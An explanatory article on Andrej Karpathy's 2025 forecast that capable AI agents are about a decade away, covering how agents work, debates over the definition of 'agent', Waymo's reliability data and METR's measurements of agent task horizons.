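# The late-2025 argument that AI agents will take a decade

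## The "year of agents" and the replies to it

The "decade of agents" is Andrej Karpathy's 2025 forecast that AI agents able to do an employee's job were about ten years away. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, carries out work on a computer instead of only answering questions. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former director of AI at Tesla, was replying to AI companies that had announced 2025 as the "year of agents". He argued that the models of the time lacked several abilities that employees have. A month later Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, said that the age of scaling, in which companies improved models mainly by increasing their size and training, was giving way to an age of research.

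How well these claims hold up depends on what agents have done since and on what "agent" means. Executives, engineers and Karpathy did not all use the word in the same way.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations, that estimates what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and produces an answer one token at a time. The model adds each new token to the text it uses to compute the next one. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each operation feeds into the next, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay the same once a company puts the model into use.

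In pre-training, the first stage of training, a program runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Each time the model predicts the next token, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy distinguished two results of this process. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The model acquires a great deal of knowledge, and it learns general procedures, such as continuing a pattern that appears only in the text in front of it.

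Reinforcement learning (RL) starts with a pre-trained model and trains it on its own scored attempts instead of examples to imitate. For a programming exercise with automatic tests, the model produces many complete attempts, called rollouts, and a program runs the tests on each. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the right answer, as long as there is a way to check it. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces a post in which Karpathy summarizes pre-training as supplying knowledge and the later stages, including RL, as supplying habits.

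The habits mattered for agents. OpenAI's o1 model made this kind of RL prominent in September 2024, and other companies followed. The software developer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on language models, quotes Karpathy's account of the result in his review of the year (Willison (2025), in *2025*). In that account, the models began to break problems into intermediate steps and go back and forth over them, and most of the progress of 2025 came from longer RL runs on models about the same size as before.

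The context window is the text that a model can read at one time, which consists of the user's request, any accompanying documents, and the model's output so far. Karpathy compared what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what is in the context window to working memory. A model that answers a question about a book from its weights will often be roughly right, but the answer gets much better if the user pastes in the chapter.

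Patel quantified the difference using Meta's Llama 3, which was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, can store 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits per training token. Each token in the context window adds about 320 kilobytes of working data, roughly 35 million times as much. Both are figures for storage space, which is only a rough measure of what a model has learned, but they give an idea of how severely training compresses its material.

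On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, lets some of that text trigger actions. The developer supplies a list of tools, such as ones for running commands, opening files and searching the web. When the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context window. The model then produces its next output, which may be another request. An agent repairing a broken program might run it, receive an error message, open the file named in the message, change a line and run the program again. The loop ends when the tests pass or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Willison thinks RL found its real use here, because a model that has learned to work in steps can change its plan as results come in.

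### An employee or a loop

Willison (2025) made this arrangement his definition of an agent. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, published that September, he wrote that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had avoided the word for about two years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. When he asked for definitions on Twitter, he collected 211 and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. Under his own definition, the goal can come from a person or another model. The only memory required is the record of earlier steps in the context window, though developers can add tools for longer-term memory.

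Karpathy expected much more of an agent. He told Patel to think of one as an employee or intern you would hire, and to ask when you would rather give your staff's work to Claude or Codex, the agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. His answer in October 2025 was that you would not, because the agents "just don't work". He said they lacked, among other things, continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skill from experience on the job.

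OpenAI's wording fell somewhere between the two. Its press material for a developers' event in October 2025 described an agent as a system that does work independently on behalf of the user. Willison (2025) added this to his collection of vague definitions. It fits both a program that repairs one bug unattended and a digital accountant, so an executive could use it to announce the accountant while selling the bug-repair program.

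Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, shows that a product can meet one definition of an agent and not the other. If a programmer describes a bug in the evening and goes home, the agent can find the faulty line, change it, run the tests and submit the change for review. This is useful work done with tools in a loop. Willison reports that by 2 December Anthropic credited Claude Code with revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and in his sense of the word, 2025 was the year of agents.

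Suppose the reviewer explains the next morning that the company never handles errors of this type that way. An intern would remember. The agent would follow the correction for the rest of the session, but a new session would start without it unless somebody had saved it in a file for the agent to load. In *Andrej Karpathy: Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk at a San Francisco startup school in June, Karpathy (2025) said that human colleagues consolidate what they learned each day when they sleep and become experts on the organization over months, but that language models do not do this by themselves. After three months the intern is worth more than on the first day, while the agent has the same weights it arrived with, so "2025 was the year of agents" was false as a claim about hiring.

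The day after the interview appeared, Willison noticed that Karpathy seemed to deny that 2025 was the year of agents, a claim Willison had accepted only the day before. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a post named after the interview, Willison (2025) concluded that they were using different definitions of agents. He agreed that agents that learn on the job and replace people were not arriving in 2025, but said coding agents had already arrived. At the end of December, he judged his forecast from the start of the year, that agents were not going to happen, "half right".

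Karpathy and Willison agree on most of the facts but expect different futures. Karpathy sees the missing abilities as hard engineering and research problems that people will solve. Willison calls replacing staff with agents science fiction, mainly because of accountability. He argues that a person can take responsibility for a decision and learn from a mistake, and that it makes no sense to put a program on a performance improvement plan. Better memory might let agents learn from mistakes, but it would not make them responsible for decisions, because responsibility depends on law and on how organizations work. An agent could therefore pass Karpathy's test for most of a job, and Willison's objection about responsibility would still apply.

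### The statements of 2025

In January 2025, company leaders predicted a "year of agents". Roytburg (2025) later recalled in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had used nearly those words. The statements that people now read as replies to this prediction came from several sources, and not all were pessimistic.

In April, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, promised more than the companies had. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicted that a new generation of agents would acquire superhuman abilities by learning predominantly from experience. According to Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, the paper is a chapter from a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. It bears only indirectly on the "year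 of agents". If the great gains are to come from experience, then agents whose abilities rest mostly on human writing are an early stage.

Patel wrote an essay in June on continual learning, which he saw models' lack of as a main obstacle to their doing people's jobs. In September he interviewed Sutton, who was much harsher about existing systems than the April paper had been. The podcast host John Coogan summed up Sutton's position as a claim that language models are a "dead end". Karpathy's interview followed within weeks, and Roytburg quotes Coogan on the "whiplash" this caused in the technology world.

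That interview came out on YouTube on 17 October under the title *Andrej Karpathy — “We’re summoning ghosts, not building animals”*. The title refers to a disagreement with Sutton. Karpathy said it would be wonderful to have a single algorithm that learns everything from scratch, as Sutton hopes, but he was not sure one exists. He regarded pre-training on human text as the practical way to get started. He was using the agents of the day in his own work and called them extremely impressive, but he complained about "over-prediction" in the industry. On 25 November Patel published his interview with Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

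Apart from the January predictions and the April paper, these statements are all connected to Patel's podcast. Patel asked his guests about continual learning, and Karpathy was explicitly picking up Patel's point when he listed it among the missing abilities. The three interviews and the essay are therefore not four independent findings of the same fault.

### Where the "decade" came from

Karpathy had already used the phrase before the interview, at the startup school on 17 June 2025. He said there that he got "very concerned" when he saw claims that 2025 was the year of agents, and he called it the decade of agents instead. He compared agents to self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, had taken him on a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in which the car needed no help. He had thought then that the problem was nearly solved, but twelve years later engineers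 were still working on it.

The June version had a different emphasis from the October one. Karpathy was advising young founders on what to build, and he recommended products with partial autonomy, in which the user decides how much to hand over and can check the results quickly. He expected developers to hand over more control as the decade went on. Wang, a writer and organizer in AI engineering, summarized the advice as fewer flashy demos and more products of this sort. On that reading, agents would be useful from the start of the "decade of agents", under close supervision. In October, when Karpathy used a human employee as the standard, the phrase sounded more like a prediction that agents would take a decade to meet it.

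The figure of ten years is older still. Around the start of July 2026, *Karpathy最新Agent观点* ("Karpathy's latest views on agents"), a Chinese article by AI寒武纪, reported a talk in which Karpathy says that agents are easy to imagine and demonstrate, but that anyone who wants to turn them into products should be ready to work for ten years. He compares them to self-driving cars and virtual reality. He also recalls that in 2016 he and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to train agents by reinforcement learning to book flights and order food on simple web pages. He says they failed because there were no language models to build on yet.

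The article presents all this as new, but it is about three years old. The same stories appear in much the same order in Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!*, an undated summary of a video whose uploader credits two posts on Twitter, now X, as its source. The posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting, show that both went up on the evening of 24 June 2023, Greenwich time, less than nine minutes apart, so the talk cannot be later than that. A Longport news item that appears to cover the same talk refers to 2023 as "this year".

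The talk's content also fits a date of mid-2023. Karpathy says that people building agents will probably not use reinforcement learning at all, and that the large laboratories have no head start over independent developers. Both remarks were reasonable then, but by the end of 2025 reinforcement learning accounted for much of what agents could do, and Anthropic and OpenAI were selling two of the best-known coding agents.

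Karpathy therefore made his ten-year estimate before there was a "year of agents" to object to, and before the products he judged in October 2025 existed. He based it on watching other technologies move from demonstration to product, and he repeated it more than two years later, when agents had changed a great deal. A decade from the first talk would end in 2033, and a decade from the interview in 2035. Readers of the Chinese article would also get the wrong idea of his position in 2026. In March of that year, Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that he was in a "state of psychosis" over trying to work out what had become possible.

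## Karpathy's argument for a decade

Karpathy gave his reasons for the ten-year figure in the first three minutes of Patel's interview, *AGI is still a decade away*. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. An agent should be a worker you would hire, "almost like an employee or an intern".
2. The agents of 2025 fail that test. "They don't have enough intelligence, they're not multimodal enough, they can't do computer use", and they lack continual learning.
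3. The problems are "tractable, they're surmountable, but they're still difficult".
4. Karpathy has spent about 15 years watching people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Karpathy's ten-year forecast is for when all of these problems will be solved. It doesn't specify how useful agents will be before then, but he expected them to improve throughout the decade.

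It is less clear whether he was forecasting agents or AGI. Patel had asked about agents, but the title of the interview is about AGI. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agreed that calling 2025 the year of agents was premature, but wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" for fixing them. He found a decade slow but "less crazy" as a forecast of full AGI, and guessed that Karpathy would not count anything much short of AGI as an agent. Karpathy's other remarks support this guess. He defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and noted that people now usually leave out physical work. A program that could do any desk job would come close to meeting that definition. Roytburg reports that after the interview, Karpathy wrote on X that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

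### Hiring a worker or buying a task

Software companies were already selling agents as digital workers when Karpathy compared them with employees, and the trade publication ITPro reported that Microsoft expected 1.3 billion of them to be in operation by 2028. If a company claims that its product can stand in for staff, it is fair to ask whether anyone would hire it. But firms often buy an agent for something narrower, such as answering customers' routine questions, which does not require it to do a whole job.

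Karpathy thought call centres were a good place to look for early automation, because the work is purely digital and consists of short, similar conversations that end with a change to a database. But he did not expect full automation even there. He imagined AI systems taking 80% of the volume and passing the other 20% to people, who would also supervise teams of five AI systems. Suppose that a centre has 50 employees who each take 20 calls a day. If software handles 800 of the 1,000 calls, ten people could take the rest at the old rate, though the hard calls would probably take longer and somebody would have to supervise the software. The software would then handle most of the calls, even though no program could do an employee's whole job.

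Karpathy also cited radiology as a reason to consider the whole job, not just one task. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that image recognition would replace radiologists. Software became very good at reading the images, but the number of radiologists grew because the job also involves patients and many other duties that are hard to separate from reading images. Karpathy said that even if call centres did replace people, he would wait a year or two to see whether they hired some of them back. Patel replied that there was already evidence of companies doing this.

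Patel pointed out that coding brought in most of the money AI companies made from selling developers access to their models, as opposed to chat subscriptions. He had expected a general technology to take over a few tasks from consultants, a few from accountants, and so on. Karpathy thought coding was different because code is text, which suits language models, and because programmers already have tools for inspecting changes to it. Patel was not satisfied, because models also disappointed him on jobs that consist entirely of text. The researcher Andy Matuschak, a friend of both men, had tried to get models to write good flashcard questions using worked examples, extra training and document retrieval, but none of these produced cards he was happy with. Mowshowitz blamed the users. He thought models could already do much of an accountant's work, and that accountants who were not getting more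 done had not learned to use them.

A software engineer defended the task standard more bluntly in the blog post *AI generated code is slop, and that's a good thing* (2025). The post argues that most engineers are there to deliver value quickly, and that Karpathy is in the "exceedingly rare" position of having some other goal. It suggests that readers who think they are exceptions too try telling their boss so at the annual review. The argument describes much commercial programming well, though a company that has to maintain its code for years also cares what the quick version will cost later.

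The employee standard is the right test of when agents could replace staff, but it is a poor guide to when they will be worth buying. Customers had already decided by October 2025 that coding agents were.

### The deficits and ways around them

"Intelligence" is the vaguest item on Karpathy's list. He said that Claude Code and Codex felt like gifted children with perfect memories, who could pass PhD-level quizzes without really knowing what they were doing. He thought the memory was part of the problem, because pre-training gives a model so much knowledge that it relies on what is common on the internet and does badly on tasks unlike anything there. He wanted researchers to isolate a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the methods of solving problems but looks up most facts. He guessed that it might need only a billion weights, compared with about a trillion in the leading models.

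Mowshowitz predicted that this idea would prove wrong. He wrote that a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". A reader replied under his post that knowledge might do harm in current training, because if a model remembers the answer to an exercise, reinforcement learning rewards it for reciting the answer and it never has to learn the reasoning. This is plausible, but neither of them offered an experiment to show how much it matters.

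The other items are more concrete, and people can work around some of them. A multimodal model handles images and sound as well as text, and computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In his June 2025 talk, Karpathy described making an app called MenuGen with AI help. It turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes, and he had it running on his laptop within a few hours. Adding logins, payments and a web address took another week, and he spent nearly all of it following instructions to click through web pages.

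An agent that was good at computer use could have saved Karpathy that week. Web services could also save that time by accepting text commands for the same steps, and he urged companies to provide them. Vercel, which hosts websites, was already replacing the word "click" in its documentation with commands an agent can run. With enough changes like these, an agent could set up a website without learning to use a mouse.

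People can make up for weak judgement in a similar way. The partly autonomous products that Karpathy recommended have what he called an "autonomy slider". In the code editor Cursor, for example, a programmer can accept a suggested line, ask for a change to one file, or let the agent change the whole project. The editor marks additions and deletions in colour so that the programmer can check them quickly. This works less well when the output is large. An agent can produce 1,000 lines in moments, but Karpathy still had to check them for bugs and security holes, so the work went only as fast as he could read. Checking is also harder in some fields. Karpathy knew of no equivalent display for presentation slides, so a user could not easily see what an agent had changed.

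Mowshowitz thought that missing context and specific difficulties with computer use were holding back agents outside coding more than a lack of intelligence was, and that much of this was "eminently solvable quickly". He also saw a substitute for continual learning, citing a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that one could in theory put everything an agent needs to know into its context window. Another reader objected that such an agent would be like an amnesiac who has to consult a book before each decision, which works for looking things up but not for acquiring a skill.

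Better models can also make a workaround unnecessary. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy later concluded that MenuGen "shouldn't exist", because a user could give Google's Gemini the photograph of the menu and get it back with the pictures drawn in.

So agents can do valuable work while some deficits remain. But the workarounds help much less in meeting Karpathy's own standard, because someone has to check the agents' work, and an employer who hires a competent worker expects to avoid most of that checking.

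### The missing brain parts

Patel asked which part of human intelligence models had most failed to reproduce, and Karpathy answered by comparing them to the brain. He likened the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to tissue from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A transformer can learn patterns in text, sound or video, and the cortex is similarly adaptable. He recalled experiments in which scientists rewired an animal's visual and auditory cortex and the animal still learned. The steps a model writes out while reasoning reminded him of the work of the prefrontal cortex, and reinforcement learning reminded him of the basal ganglia. He could not think of an obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, or to the amygdala, which he associated with emotions and instincts. He also thought that nobody had reproduced various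 older brain structures.

He hedged this heavily, saying that the analogy was imperfect and might not be the best way to think about the question. He suggested that the cerebellum might not matter for thought, so engineers could perhaps skip it. He was not sure that anyone should be trying to build a copy of the brain, and called himself "an engineer mostly at heart". Earlier in the interview he had warned against comparing models with animals, because animals are products of evolution while models are made by imitating human text. He then returned to the question of hiring, saying that you would not hire one of these models as an intern because of deficits that "we all intuitively feel" when talking to it.

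Mowshowitz called the answer a "type mismatch" because he wanted to know which abilities were missing and Karpathy had named parts of the brain. The objection is good. The inability to form lasting memories is a clear gap, but it was already on the list as continual learning. The amygdala would matter only if a digital accountant needed something like emotions, which Karpathy did not argue. Some parts of the brain may be unnecessary and others may have substitutes, so counting the unmatched parts cannot show how much work is left.

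### Where the ten years come from

Patel asked why Karpathy had chosen a decade, since he could see that continual learning was missing but had no idea whether it would take five, ten or 50 years. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition and "a bit of an extrapolation" from his own experience. He gave no range and no separate estimates for the individual problems.

He also did not say what he had averaged. If he meant the time each problem would take, an average is the wrong quantity. If separate teams solved three of the problems in two years each and the fourth took 30, the average would be nine years, but the complete employee would not be ready until year 30. He was more likely describing an overall impression.

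Two other remarks make the figure look less arbitrary. Karpathy thought that training methods needed "three or four or five more" major updates. He also recalled that an earlier advance, turning text predictors into assistants by having them imitate example conversations, took two to three years. At that pace, the new updates would take six to 15 years if they came one after another. Ten years is near the middle of that range, although Karpathy did not do this calculation himself and researchers can work on several ideas at once.

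Karpathy also points to earlier attempts to build agents too soon, but these are weaker support for his forecast. Around 2013, researchers began training agents to play Atari games, and OpenAI later put much of its effort into games too. Karpathy calls this a misstep. His own project at OpenAI, part of a programme called Universe, was an agent that used web pages. It started with almost no knowledge and typed and clicked more or less at random, so it rarely completed a task and had too few successes to learn from. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of language models, which already contain much of the knowledge that his agent lacked.

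That episode shows that the language model had to come first. It implies another long wait only if agents still lack something equally fundamental, and Karpathy said only that "maybe" some parts were missing. Mowshowitz drew almost the opposite lesson, that new capabilities tend to follow quickly once the groundwork exists. Computer use was still on Karpathy's list some nine years after he started working on it, which supports his view, although for most of that time nobody had a language model good enough to build on.

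Karpathy had another reason to expect steady progress. He rebuilt a 1989 neural network by Yann LeCun that recognized handwritten digits, then updated it with 33 years of newer methods. The better algorithms alone roughly halved its errors. To reduce them further, he needed ten times as much training data and much longer training. He summed up his conclusion as "everything plus 20%", meaning that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together and none of them dominates.

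Mowshowitz suspected that this was the real disagreement. He asked what would happen if engineers kept just one ingredient, such as the architecture, at GPT-3's level and used modern methods and budgets for the others. He implied that models would still improve a great deal, so progress would not depend on improving every ingredient. More importantly, he thought it "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to resemble the one before, since investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research.

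Karpathy replied to the last point that models were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, which building better models requires. When Patel suggested that this made a sudden acceleration less likely, Karpathy agreed that it was part of why his timelines were "a bit longer". Commenters in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, debated the same question. One expected AI to contribute to its own development and bring fast acceleration within two years, and others asked for evidence. Another raised the possibility that reliability might stop improving before agents were good enough, in which case ten years would be too short.

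Karpathy's 15 years of watching predictions do not settle the question either. He said that "very reputable people" kept getting their timelines wrong. Mowshowitz accepted that many specific forecasts had failed, but argued that AI as a whole had advanced much further than most people expected, certainly since 2018. Averaging only the failed promises gives a longer wait than averaging everything that happened, and Karpathy did not say which cases he had in mind.

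### Hype, fundraising and optimism

The most widely quoted word of the interview was "slop". Karpathy used it while explaining why agents were little help with nanochat, a small and unusual program he had written for training a chatbot. He said the industry was "making too big of a jump" and pretending that the results were amazing. He suggested that "maybe they're trying to fundraise" but said he was not sure what was going on. Moments later he said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work."

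Near the end, Karpathy said more firmly that much of the over-prediction was "honestly just fundraising" and that some of it was a way of turning attention into money. He didn't name a company or give an example. A company that needs investors has a reason to exaggerate, but its forecast could still be right, so whether the charge is fair depends on how the products perform.

In the same answer he said, "I'm actually optimistic. I think this will work." He explained that he sounded pessimistic only because he was reacting to claims on his Twitter timeline that made no sense to him. He did not think companies were building too many data centres, and he called Claude Code and Codex "miraculous technology" that had not existed a year earlier. He wanted forecasts to be realistic partly because governments might act on them.

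Much of the reaction overlooked this. Roytburg's article described AGI as "at least a decade away", whereas Karpathy had said about a decade. It also quoted Prithvir Jhaveri, the head of a company that tracks prediction markets, who wrote that if this interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Coogan made fun of the mood by saying it was time to go back to sticks and stones. He also noted that the forecast was close to one by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had written in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years).

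Other critics thought Karpathy made ten years sound too calm. Karpathy expected AI to spread gradually, as computers and mobile phones had, and economic growth to stay near 2% a year even after AGI. Patel objected that a machine able to replace a worker amounts to extra labour, so billions of them would affect the economy more like a huge rise in population than a new gadget. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced but did not share the intuition. Mowshowitz replied that slower and smoother progress gives people more time but does not change the outcome. He also quoted Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the "anti hype" position, when it was not obvious that a decade would be long enough to prepare.

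## Why reliability takes so long

Karpathy based much of his estimate for agents on self-driving cars. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and when Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, he said it had taken longer than that and, in October 2025, was still nowhere near done. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, about 28 years before his faultless Waymo ride, which he now placed in about 2014.

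### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the progress from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine; at 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. A good demonstration needs only the first nine. Each new nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and Karpathy said each takes the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had gone through "three nines or two nines" in five years, with more still to go.

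Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability removes only nine failures in a thousand, but it takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%, which removes 90. One likely reason is that the common failures get fixed first, and those left over are rare and mostly unrelated. Engineers see a failure about every ten trips at 90% but have to wait about a thousand trips for one at 99.9%, and fixing it may not prevent the next one.

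Karpathy based the rule on experience and gave no measurements for it. The rule also describes how much work each nine takes, not how much time. Two or three nines in five years comes to roughly two years each, but a field with more money and better tools could do the same work faster.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had very few cars and lost money on them. He said that people in remote centres helped the cars, and that there were more of these people than passengers might expect, but that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

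In March 2026 Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, across ten American cities, according to *Waymo*, on the Greek news site Liberal.gr. By September it was opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo is still small compared with Uber, which provides more than a million rides an hour worldwide and so matches Waymo's weekly total in about half an hour.

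California's regulator publishes enough data to check the remark about hidden helpers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about once for every 25 rides. The cars had 201 collisions, about one for every 20,000 rides, and the regulator counts any contact, however minor. (Both totals include incidents while the cars drove empty.)

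Waymo's cars have fewer than two nines of reliability if a call for help counts as a failure, and more than four if only a collision does. Karpathy was right that people remain involved, but they step in occasionally rather than drive the cars remotely. A crash can kill someone, while a stopped car is usually a nuisance, so Waymo can run a public service even with so many interruptions.

His doubts about cost have proved more accurate. Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for nearly 48% of the miles they drove in California that quarter, and the company had kept them off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Karpathy's standard for finished self-driving is that people no longer need a driver's licence, and service in 14 cities is far from meeting it.

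### How small errors add up

Agents need to be very reliable at each step because their work consists of long chains of steps, and an error in any one of them can spoil the result. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time regardless of what happened before, and nobody repairs errors. The agent would complete the whole task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time, and at 90% per step, about once in 38,000 attempts.

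The same calculation shows how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to one half. At 99% reliability per step it can take 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can take 693, so one more nine makes the task ten times as long. If Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same amount of work, then so does each tenfold increase in task length, and steady effort would produce exponential growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish half the time. Task length could therefore grow quickly even while agents approach perfect reliability slowly.

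### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) turned this reasoning into a model that he could compare with data from METR, a research organization that gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. METR summarizes an agent's performance by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

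Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon and behaves like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is h multiplied by log 0.8 / log 0.5, or 0.322. Ord worked out how long a user would have to wait for higher reliability if horizons kept doubling every seven months, as METR had found:

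| Success rate required | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | Wait after the 50% horizon reaches a given length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | about 6 years |

Each nine after the first takes another two years, which happens to be close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla. The wait depends entirely on the doubling time, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says may have fallen to four months in 2024. At that rate, each nine would take about 13 months.

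Ord's model did reasonably well on the best agent he had data for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15. The model did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. An agent with a half-life of 289 minutes should fail about 6% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes, but METR's curve puts Opus 4.5's failure rate on them at 20%.

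Some of this gap may be noise. METR had few long tasks at the time, and its margin of error for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20. At the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes. But earlier agents showed a gap in the same direction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

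Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The formula gives an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but the reported figure is 3 hours 6 minutes. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the true gap could be larger. The ratio between the two horizons, at least 5, looks better than Opus 4.5's 11, but it would be rash to conclude that reliability has caught up, since METR had meanwhile enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

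Opus 4.5 could finish half of the tasks that take a person most of an afternoon, but a user who wanted it to succeed four times in five had to limit it to tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

### Hard tasks or long ones

The most likely explanation for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent might have a half-life of 16 minutes on a quarter of its tasks, perhaps because they involve something it is bad at, and a half-life of a little over eight hours on the rest. Its average success rate would then be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, the same as Opus 4.5. Nearly all its failures on short tasks would come from the first group. Its developers would do better to find out what those tasks have in common than to make every step slightly more reliable.

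*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, replaces the chain of steps with a model that treats a task's length as something like the strength of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The predicted 80% horizon is 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is right, and 72 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is still far too high.

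Another possibility is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time. A shape parameter of 1 means the rate is constant, and a value below 1 means it falls. The leading models had shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had one of about 0.37. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors. Newer models failed less often overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value. Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

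He may have given it up too soon. The imaginary agent above has a constant failure rate on each task, yet its average curve falls steeply and then flattens, because nearly all the long tasks it finishes come from the easier group. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a general version: curves of this kind can never show that the failure rate declines within a task. Running the same agent on the same task several times helps. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining rate, and for the five strongest models in METR's older data the evidence suggested a rising one. That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of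 the mathematics.

The disagreement matters most at the success rates employers would want. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the measured results about equally well, but Hamilton's makes the 99% horizon a twentieth as long. Ord called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 very easy tasks. So nobody can tell from METR's chart when agents will succeed at 99% of day-long tasks, let alone 99.9%.

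### Reliability apart from accuracy

A success rate averages over many tasks, so it doesn't show how an agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve measures of this, grouped under four headings. Consistency is whether repeated runs go the same way. Robustness is whether an agent copes with faults and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

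Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why accuracy is not enough. An agent that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² on that task, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two has 80% accuracy and a perfect consistency score of 1. A second agent that solves each of the ten tasks on four attempts out of five has the same accuracy but scores 0.36. An employer could give the first agent only the eight tasks it solves, but would have to check every result from the second.

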